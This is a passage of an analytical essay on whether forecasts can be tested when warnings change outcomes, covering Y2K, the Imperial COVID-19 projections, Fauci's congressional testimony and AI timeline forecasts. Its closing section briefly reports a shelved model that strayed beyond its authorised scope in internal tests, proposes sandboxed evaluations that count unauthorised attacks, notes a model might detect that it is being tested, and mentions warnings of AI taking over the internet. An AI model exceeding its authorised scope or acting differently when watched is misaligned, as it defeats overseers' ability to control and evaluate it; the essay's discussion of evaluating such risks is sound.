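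Quiggin's better comparison is with small businesses and schools in the countries that spent heavily. Many of them found the problem too hard and fell back on fixing what failed, as Quiggin recalls in *Y2K*, and few critical problems appeared anywhere. They used the same kinds of computers as their neighbours, so Hamre's explanation does not cover them. However, a small firm mostly runs standard programs that a supplier corrects, and it can write invoices by hand for a week. A bank with millions of lines of its own code cannot rely on a supplier's corrections or work by hand. Fixing on failure was probably right for small firms, but their experience is weak evidence about banks.

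The embedded chips come closest to providing a direct measure of the Y2K danger. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2 to 3 per cent of them to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001 per cent. Among 10 million chips, that means 100 failures instead of 200,000 to 300,000, so most of the danger from chips had never existed. The committee could still defend the money spent while 2 to 3 per cent was the best estimate, but that defence is weaker for money spent on chips after the tests.

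Stephen Horn, who led the House's oversight, argued that corporate boards would not have let private companies waste hundreds of millions of dollars (Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000)). But boards had reason to overspend, because a director who approved an unnecessary repair risked very little, while one whose payroll system failed could expect a lawsuit. Quiggin's complaint that almost no peer-reviewed research had compared the possible responses is harder to answer. Without such research, nobody can say how much of the $100 billion was wasted. The fault was real and big organisations had to repair it, but the forecasts for chips and foreign countries were far too high.

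### How Report 9 reached its totals

Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London published the most influential epidemic forecast of 2020 on 16 March. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually called Report 9, simulated individuals who could infect each other at home, at school, at work and elsewhere.

Two numbers largely determine the result. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. The group took it to be 2.4. New infections begin to fall once 1 − 1/2.4, or about 58 per cent, of people are immune, but those already infected keep passing the virus on, and in the simulation 81 per cent eventually caught it. The infection fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die, was 0.9 per cent. For Great Britain's 65 million people, a rough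 calculation gives

65,000,000 × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 470,000 deaths

The full simulation gave 510,000 deaths. For the United States, the same multiplication gives about 2.4 million. The simulation gave a lower figure, 2.2 million, largely because Americans are younger on average. Neither simulated total includes people who would have died because hospitals were full.

Both totals were conditional projections. They assumed that governments imposed no controls and that nobody changed their behaviour, which the report itself called unlikely. It also projected deaths in Great Britain under two other policies:

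| Assumed policy | Projected deaths (R₀ = 2.4) | Was the condition met? |
|---|---|---|
| No controls and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | No |
| Mitigation: isolate the sick, quarantine their households and shield the old for a few months | About 250,000 | No, the government gave up this policy |
| Suppression: keep everyone apart whenever intensive care fills up, for two years | 8,700 to 98,000, depending on the measures and how early they start | Roughly |

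The United Kingdom had recorded about 190,000 deaths from COVID-19 by the spring of 2022, far below 510,000 but about twice the highest figure for suppression. The comparison is rough because Britain relaxed its restrictions at different times than in the simulation, more contagious variants appeared, and vaccines arrived sooner than the group had assumed.

### The forecast he did not retract

Ferguson gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee by video on 25 March, two days after the lockdown began, while recovering from the virus himself. According to the transcript, *Oral evidence* (2020), he told MPs that with a lockdown deaths were unlikely to exceed about 20,000 and "could be substantially lower than that". In another answer he put deaths under mitigation at more than 200,000. He was also raising his estimate of the reproduction number to 3 or slightly more,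 because the epidemic was growing faster in Europe than the early Chinese data had suggested.

The Daily Wire, an American conservative site, reported that Neil Ferguson had "drastically downgraded" his estimates, and The Federalist said he had walked back his predictions. The supposed cut was from about 550,000 deaths to 20,000. Sullum (2020), in *No, British Epidemiologist Neil Ferguson Has Not 'Drastically Downgraded' His Worst-Case Projection*, pointed out that the two figures were for different policies, and that Report 9, published nine days earlier, had included both a high and a low estimate. Sullum did find a real tension, because if the virus spread faster than Ferguson's group had thought, more people had probably caught it already, and the share who died should be lower. Ferguson replied that his estimate of lethality had not changed. An antibody survey in England that summer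 put the fatality ratio at about 0.9 per cent, which supports him.

Ferguson's testable forecast, 20,000 deaths with a lockdown, was too optimistic, so critics who accused him of alarmism had picked the wrong number. Britain did lock down, but by 25 April more than 20,000 people had died in hospitals alone. He had repeated a range of 7,000 to 20,000 as late as early April, according to Dawn's *UK coronavirus deaths could reach 7,000 to 20,000* (2020). In June he told the same committee that scientists had "underestimated how far into the epidemic" the country was (Science|Business' *Report on March 12 warned of up to 250,000 deaths*).

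He also suggested on 25 March that as many as half to two-thirds of those dying of COVID-19 might have died by the end of the year anyway. The lockdown can't explain the error in this claim, because a lockdown changes how many people die much more than it changes how ill the victims were beforehand. In England and Wales, about 76,000 more people than usual died in 2020, and about 81,000 death certificates mentioned COVID-19. If his upper figures had been right, the excess should have been much smaller than the COVID-19 total.

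American legislators heard conditional projections too. In March 2020 Congress's attending physician told Senate staff at a closed meeting to expect 70 to 150 million infections in the country. On 11 March Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease specialist, told a House committee that he could give no realistic number until he knew how the country would respond, but that without aggressive measures the outbreak could affect many millions. On 30 June he told senators that new cases, then above 40,000 a day, could reach 100,000 "if this does not turn around". Daily cases passed 100,000 in early November. But the summer surge had turned around in August before a new one began, and Fauci had given no date, so it is hard to say whether he was right.

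Officials could also err by dismissing the worst case. Ferguson told a Lords committee on 2 June 2020 that policymakers had not expected to see it, according to Research Professional News' *Neil Ferguson says policymakers didn’t think we were going to see the reasonable worst case*. Officials can easily discount a projection that assumes nobody acts because they expect that somebody will, even when nobody has yet.

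### How many deaths did restrictions prevent?

In June 2020 another study from Imperial estimated that restrictions had saved about 3.1 million lives in 11 European countries by 4 May, including 470,000 in Britain (NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020)). The researchers compared recorded deaths with a simulation in which the virus kept spreading as it had before governments stepped in. The estimate therefore includes lives that would have been saved without restrictions, by precautions people took on their own.

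Those precautions may have been large. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used American mobile phone data to compare neighbouring areas with different rules. They found that visits to businesses fell by about 60 per cent, and that legal orders explained only 7 percentage points of the fall. Britain had recorded roughly 30,000 deaths by 4 May 2020. If voluntary caution alone would have limited deaths to 130,000, restrictions saved 100,000 lives, not 470,000. But some people stayed at home by choice because they had read forecasts like Report 9, so the warning may have saved lives in addition to those saved by the restrictions.

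Other estimates are much lower. In 2022 the economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke combined earlier studies and concluded that lockdowns in the spring of 2020 had cut deaths by 0.2 per cent. Critics objected that the analysis excluded epidemic models and gave a few studies most of the weight. A Royal Society review in 2023 found good evidence that restrictions reduced the spread of the virus, especially when several were used together.

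Comparing countries settles as little about the 2020 epidemic models as it did about Y2K. Sweden never ordered people to stay at home. By July 2020 its Covid-19 death rate was about ten times Norway's but lower than Britain's, so each side can cite a comparison that supports its view.

The effect of the lockdown's timing is also disputed. Ferguson said that locking down a week earlier would have cut the final death toll "by at least a half", because infections had been doubling every three to four days (The London Economic). At that rate infections would about quadruple in a week, so his claim was cautious if the rate was right. But the statistician Simon Wood inferred from the dates of deaths that infections had probably begun to fall before the lockdown. If he is right, people were already keeping apart, and an earlier order would have made less difference.

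A second British model, summarised in the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases*, projected 350,000 deaths without controls and 50,000 under the strictest lockdowns. Both groups therefore projected that an uncontrolled epidemic would kill hundreds of thousands of people, and later debate was mostly about to what extent the epidemic would have been uncontrolled.

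### AI forecasts after a pause

AI companies have started to take precautions, so forecasts of AI disaster will soon be as hard to judge as Ferguson's. OpenAI paused some training in August 2026 and much more in September. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. If 2027 passes without a disaster, Kokotajlo can say that such steps helped, while sceptics can argue that there was nothing to prevent.

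Evaluators can still test a model that a company trained and then shelved, but not one that it postponed and never trained. They could run the shelved model in an isolated simulation of the internet, with its safeguards off, and count how often it attacks targets it was not told to attack. That would estimate the harm a release might have done, as the chip tests did for Y2K, although the model might detect that it was being tested.

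Companies that did not pause provide another comparison, with the same flaw as Quiggin's. Google kept releasing frontier models that autumn. If they do no harm, sceptics will say the pauses elsewhere were unnecessary. But Google may have borrowed safety methods from its rivals, or its models may have been less able to do damage.

Witnesses can reduce the problem by stating what a forecast depends on when they make it. MPs could see that Ferguson's estimate of 20,000 deaths was too low because he had made it conditional on a lockdown, which then happened. Jacob Coxon's forecast that humanity would lose control of AI applied only to the current path. He gave no date, and almost any new law or pause could count as leaving that path, so nothing that happens could prove him wrong.

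Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028, but legislators also need to know how much he expects a pause to delay that date. He might say that it moves back a month for every month in which all the leading companies stop. A six-month halt would then move it to the middle of 2029. If AI research still needed people in 2032, he could not attribute the delay to the halt.

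When a warning may change the outcome, forecasts of capability are easier to test than forecasts of harm. Better safeguards might prevent the takeover of the internet that Amodei warned of, but evaluators could still test agents on a sealed network to see whether they were able to carry it out.

Unless it is checked, the preparedness paradox can excuse any failed forecast, because somebody has nearly always taken some precaution. A witness who says that precautions prevented the predicted harm should have to show that they were big enough to do so. A six-week delay at one company cannot explain five years without the predicted catastrophe. The evidence should also be independent of the original forecast, since a forecaster who estimates the avoided harm using the same assumptions will usually conclude that the warning was right. A committee can prepare for this defense by asking at the hearing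 what result would show that the witness was wrong even if legislators followed every recommendation.

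## Changing advice and lost credibility: COVID-19 testimony

Neil Ferguson mostly gave MPs forecasts, but American health officials also gave Congress advice, some of which they changed within weeks. They usually had good reasons but did not always explain them at the time. In August 2026 a Senate committee voted to hold the best known of these officials, Anthony Fauci, in contempt of Congress after he refused to answer questions about his earlier statements.

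### Advice to Congress in 2020

Fauci, who ran the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, told a House committee on 11 March 2020 that the new virus was ten times as lethal as seasonal flu, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coronavirus Is 10 Times Deadlier Than Seasonal Flu, Fauci Says* (2020). Flu kills about 0.1 per cent of the people who catch it, so he meant about 1 per cent. Official estimates were then around 3 per cent, but Fauci allowed for mild cases that nobody had diagnosed, as 98.7 The River's *Dr. Fauci before House Committee talking about Coronavirus. Pay attention!* (2020) explains. If doctors had found only one infection in three, 3 deaths per 100 known cases would become

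3 ÷ 300 = 1 per cent

Two weeks earlier, Fauci and two colleagues had made the same kind of correction in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and suggested that the rate might be well below 1 per cent. His March figure was close to what antibody surveys later found.

The next day Fauci told the same committee that the country's testing system was not set up for what people needed. "It is a failing," he said. "Let's admit it." On 12 May he warned senators that states that reopened too early could set off outbreaks they could not control. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who wanted schools to open, replied that Fauci was not the "end-all". Fauci agreed and said he gave advice on public health, not the economy. His answer was useful because it left senators to weigh the danger he described against the harm of closed schools.

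Robert Redfield, the CDC director, was less careful on 16 September. He told a Senate subcommittee that a mask was "more guaranteed to protect me against COVID" than a vaccine, because a vaccine might produce an immune response in only 70 per cent of people. Two months later, trials of the first vaccines found about 95 per cent protection against illness, and no trial of masks has found a similar effect.

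Officials changed their positions during the pandemic for quite different reasons:

| Earlier position | Later position | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people should not wear masks (February 2020) | Everyone should cover their face in public (April 2020) | New evidence, though officials had also wanted to save masks for hospitals |
| Immunity in 60 to 70 per cent of people would stop the epidemic (2020) | It might take up to 85 per cent (December 2020) | Partly wording chosen to influence behaviour |
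| Pupils should sit six feet apart (2020) | Three feet is usually enough (March 2021) | New evidence, and a value judgement that officials had presented as science |
| Vaccinated people can go without masks indoors (May 2021) | They should wear them where the virus is spreading fast (July 2021) | New evidence about the Delta variant |
| The government never funded "gain-of-function" research in Wuhan (May 2021) | It did, in the broad sense of the term (May 2024) | Documents, and a dispute over the definition |

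### What officials knew about masks

In February 2020 officials knew that hospitals were short of masks, but nobody knew how well masks would protect the public. Trials of masks against influenza had mostly been small, with mixed results. It was plausible that a mask would stop an infected person from spreading the virus, but the case for masking everyone depended on how often people without symptoms passed it on. Fauci had said on 31 January that such people could spread the virus. He relied on a German report that soon proved doubtful, because the woman it described as having no symptoms had had mild ones.

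Their statements were more definite. Redfield told a House subcommittee on 27 February that masks had no role in the community and should go to health workers. Two days later the surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told people on Twitter to stop buying masks. He said they were "NOT effective" for the general public and that a shortage would endanger health workers. Adams's two claims could both be true, since nurses work close to patients and are trained in fitting masks. But many people reasonably wondered why masks were useless to them but essential to a nurse. Adams could have said that the benefit to the public was uncertain and that hospitals needed the masks more.

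On 3 April the CDC recommended cloth face coverings, citing new studies of spread by people without symptoms. In June Fauci told an interviewer that officials had worried about the mask shortage, and critics concluded that he had lied in the spring to protect supplies. But in a private email of 5 February 2020, released in 2021, Fauci had told a former health secretary that a drugstore mask was "not really effective in keeping out virus" and advised her not to wear one on a trip. One traveller's mask would not have caused a shortage, so he probably believed his advice. The email does not show what Redfield and Adams believed.

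In the best later trial, Jason Abaluck and colleagues promoted masks in about half of 600 Bangladeshi villages, which raised the share of people wearing them properly from 13 to 42 per cent. Symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests fell by about 9 per cent, a result that doesn't support the certainty officials expressed in either February or September. The effect might have been larger if more people had worn masks, but Redfield had no such trial when he compared masks with vaccines.

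### Numbers without a trial behind them

In a closed interview in January 2024, Fauci told House investigators that the rule to keep six feet apart "sort of just appeared". The Republican majority's staff concluded that the rule was "likely not based on any science or data" (House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic (2024)). At a public hearing on 3 June, Fauci said he had meant that no trial had compared different distances (Advisory Board (2024)).

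His explanation is reasonable but incomplete. Large droplets from a cough fall to the ground within a metre or two, so there was a scientific reason for people to keep apart. But nothing in that research singled out six feet, and the World Health Organization recommended one metre. The Washington Times (2024) notes that scientists later found the virus also travels in fine airborne particles, which weakened the case for any fixed distance.

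The exact number mattered a great deal to schools. If pupils sit in a square grid, each needs

6 × 6 = 36 square feet at six feet apart, or 3 × 3 = 9 at three feet

A room therefore holds about four times as many pupils at the shorter distance. Choosing a distance meant weighing infections against lost schooling. Scientists could estimate both, but their estimates could not determine how many missed lessons were worth accepting to prevent one infection.

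Asked why he had not spoken up, Fauci said the CDC had made the rule and it was not right for him "to be publicly challenging" it. John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican and a doctor, told him that his silence had fuelled "the fracture of trust in American scientists". Agencies that contradict each other in an emergency also confuse people, but Fauci could have supported the rule and still said that nobody had tested the number.

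Fauci gave a weaker answer about masks for children under five. He said that "you couldn't do the study" because the epidemic was killing thousands of Americans a day (Fox News, *Dr. Anthony Fauci addresses House Oversight Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic*). The Bangladeshi trial, which covered adults, suggests that researchers could have tested masks on children too.

Fauci's estimate of the herd immunity threshold is the clearest case of wording chosen for its effect. In December 2020 he told the *New York Times* that he had raised his estimate of the share of people who must be immune before an epidemic dies down, partly because polls showed more Americans willing to be vaccinated, which made him think "I can nudge this up a bit". He said the true figure was probably between 70 and 90 per cent. His later numbers were within that range, but the public could not tell that he was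 responding to polls as well as to evidence.

Brad Wenstrup, the Ohio Republican who chaired the June hearing, accepted that distancing made sense but complained that the public "didn't get to see the scientific data" behind official mandates (Rev's *Dr. Fauci Testifies on Federal Response to COVID-19 Pandemic*). In July 2021, for example, the CDC told vaccinated people to resume wearing masks three days before it published the outbreak data behind the change. Fauci said in his defence that officials had acted while thousands were dying each day, and that people should now examine whether each measure was appropriate and lasted too long (Good Morning America's *Key takeaways*). That urgency justifies acting on weak evidence, but not letting people think the evidence was strong.

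### The Wuhan grants and the Fifth Amendment

On 11 May 2021, Fauci told Paul that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had never funded gain-of-function research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the city where the pandemic began. In July, Paul reminded Fauci that lying to Congress is a crime and asked whether he wanted to retract the statement, which Fauci refused to do.

CityNews' *Anthony Fauci again faces questions from Senate Republicans about pandemic origins* (2026) explains that the dispute depended on two meanings of "gain-of-function research." In the broad sense, the term covers a wide range of experiments that give a virus new abilities. In the narrow sense, which Fauci says he was using, it means especially risky experiments that make a potential pandemic virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that, in one experiment under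 its grant, mice infected with a modified bat virus had become sicker than those infected with the original. NIH also said that the viruses involved were too different from the pandemic virus to have turned into it. In May 2024 NIH's deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, told the House subcommittee that the agency had funded gain-of-function research in the broad sense. Fauci's statement was defensible under the narrow definition, but it would have misled a listener who did not know about that definition.

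Paul subpoenaed Fauci again in 2026 and, days before the hearing on 29 July, released over 1,000 pages of Fauci's diary. Fauci wrote in it that "there was not total agreement" about the virus's origin on a call with other scientists on 1 February 2020. He later wrote that he was almost certain it had evolved naturally but kept an open mind, according to KIOS's *Anthony Fauci invokes Fifth Amendment in Rand Paul Senate hearing* (2026). Paul claimed that what Fauci wrote and what he told the country were "two different stories". But Fauci had already described some of his early uncertainty in interviews and a 2024 memoir, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fauci invokes Fifth Amendment and declines to testify* (2026). The virologist Felicia Goodrum told NPR that the early questions were "normal scientific questioning".

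Critics have a better case against "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2", which several scientists from that call published in March 2020. They wrote that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible", although some of them had taken the idea seriously weeks before. They say new data changed their minds. Many scientists still think a natural origin is more likely, but American intelligence agencies remained divided in 2021, so the paper had ruled out too much. In August 2026 David Morens, a former adviser to Fauci, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to defraud the United States (Etzel (2026), in *Former Fauci aide pleads guilty to COVID-19 conspiracy*). Emails released in 2024 had shown him discussing how to avoid public records requests. The plea and emails are evidence of concealment by one official, but they don't show where the virus came from. A Republican-led House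 panel had found nothing linking Fauci himself to wrongdoing.

At the July hearing Fauci invoked his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination more than 100 times, including when Josh Hawley asked him the colour of his tie (ARY News, *Fauci invokes Fifth Amendment at Rand Paul-led US Senate COVID hearing*, 2026). President Biden's January 2025 pardon of Fauci did not cover later testimony. The committee backed the contempt resolution 8 to 5. In September it tried to grant immunity to a former Fauci aide so that she would have to testify, but won only 8 of the 10 votes it needed (NBC Palm Springs, *Senate panel rejects effort to grant immunity to former Fauci aide*, 2026).

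In *Anthony Fauci and the Justice Department*, an advocacy newsletter, Brandenburg (2026) argues that the senators wanted answers that would not fully match everything Fauci had said in half a century. Paul says he wanted accountability. Whatever his motive, a scientist who faces prosecution over inconsistencies has a strong reason not to tell Congress that he has changed his mind. Two months later, Hawley chaired the "Rogue AI" hearing for a subcommittee of the same committee.

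### Whose confidence fell

Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) gives the share who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount". The figures for each party include people who lean towards it.

| Survey | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
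|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 86% | 82% | about 90% |
| April 2020 | 87% | 85% | about 90% |
| November 2020 | 84% | 77% | about 90% |
| December 2021 | 77% | 63% | about 90% |
| October 2023 | 73% | 61% | 86% |
| October 2025 | 77% | 65% | 90% |

Republicans' confidence fell by 22 percentage points between April 2020 and December 2021 and has barely changed since, so the hearings of 2024 and 2026 cannot have caused the fall. Fourteen of those points were lost after November 2020, a period that included a new president, the vaccination campaign and vaccine mandates.

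Democrats heard the same reversals on masks and distancing, but their confidence hardly changed, so changing advice can't fully explain the loss of trust. It may still have damaged trust among people who already disliked the restrictions. Party loyalty also affects trust in official information. KSL's *As midterms approach, new poll finds that few Americans trust campaigns* reports that Democrats have become more sceptical of federal information under President Trump.

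The decline extends beyond the United States. In the countries that the Wellcome Global Monitor surveyed before, during and after the pandemic, the share of people with at least some trust in science rose from 77 per cent in 2018 to 80 in 2020, then fell to 72 in 2025. Gale reports in *Trust in science falls as Covid-era confidence fades, finds global survey* that strong trust fell furthest among people struggling financially. Wellcome's chief executive thinks political fights over the pandemic probably contributed, but the survey can't establish the cause.

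Experiments can isolate the immediate effect of a reversal. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran five survey experiments on COVID-19 projections with more than 6,000 Americans. Emphasising uncertainty sometimes reduced trust. Playing it down raised support for science-based policies at first, but a later reversal of the projections could weaken that gain or even reduce trust in science. Charlotte Dries and colleagues reported in 2024 that when the evidence changed, people lost less trust if the original message had admitted uncertainty.

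In 2021, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues found that openly describing a vaccine's drawbacks made Americans and Danes less willing to take it but more trusting of health authorities. An official who needs people to act immediately may therefore be tempted to sound certain, which may leave later officials less trusted. None of these experiments can show how much of the fall in Pew's surveys came from reversals in advice, because reading a few short messages is not comparable to living through two years of closed schools and political argument.

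### AI forecasters who change their dates

Daniel Kokotajlo has changed his forecasts more often than Fauci changed his advice on masks. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists his median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the dates by which he thought AGI had a 50 per cent chance of existing. The paper defines AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks. Kokotajlo's median moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in late 2022, then back to the end of 2030 by January 2026. His colleague Eli Lifland's median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, and then to 2035.

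They gave reasons for many of these changes. Kokotajlo wrote in February 2025 that an argument by Lifland and another researcher had persuaded him to move to 2028, and in November that progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, the scenario he and Lifland had published that April. In 2026 they moved their dates for automating AI companies' programming earlier again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) sets out one of the calculations, which starts from u, the number of times faster that AI makes programmers at AI companies work. The authors assume that u − 1 doubles every d months, and Kokotajlo expects full automation of programming when u reaches about 20:

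months remaining = d × log₂(19 ÷ (u − 1))

| Speed-up today (u) | Doubling time (d) | Months remaining | Date, counting from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, Kokotajlo's estimate | 5 months, his estimate | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.2, the top of a range METR measured | 5 months | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic staff | 5 months | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months, based on the same survey | 15 | November 2027 |

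A senator who distrusts the forecast can see which assumption to question. METR thought its own figure was too low, while Anthropic's employees may overrate their company's product. Kokotajlo's even odds by the end of 2028 were for AI research as a whole, which involves more than programming, so his date is not directly comparable with those in the table.

A published record also lets outsiders look for bias. A forecaster who uses evidence well should not know which way he will revise next. If he now says 50 per cent and expects to say either 70 or 30 after the next piece of news, the two must be equally likely:

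0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = 50

Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row, which is weak evidence that he had been reacting too slowly, since five moves in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in sixteen. He admitted in 2022 that he had badly underestimated progress on two tests.

The record has faults. In the August update, the forecasters conceded that they had never made clear whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Their dates now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so the older ones are not strictly comparable. The forecasters also grade their own scenario, and estimate that events are moving at 70 to 90 per cent of its speed.

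Publishing reasons did not prevent misreadings. *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Lifland and colleagues complained that it and other newspapers had compared an old most likely year with a new median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029 and the rest later. His most likely year is 2027, but his median is 2029. A reporter who compared the two would report a two-year delay even though the forecast had not changed.

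Opponents can use an honest revision much as Paul used Fauci's diary, by quoting the old statement beside the new one and omitting what happened in between. Publishing the reason for the change lets anyone supply what was omitted. Critics could attribute Sam Altman's reversal on compulsory vetting to commercial interest more easily than they could Kokotajlo's revised date, but they could argue that a date that keeps moving is worthless. Kokotajlo's best protection is to give legislators the old date, the new date and the reason himself, before an opponent quotes only the old one.
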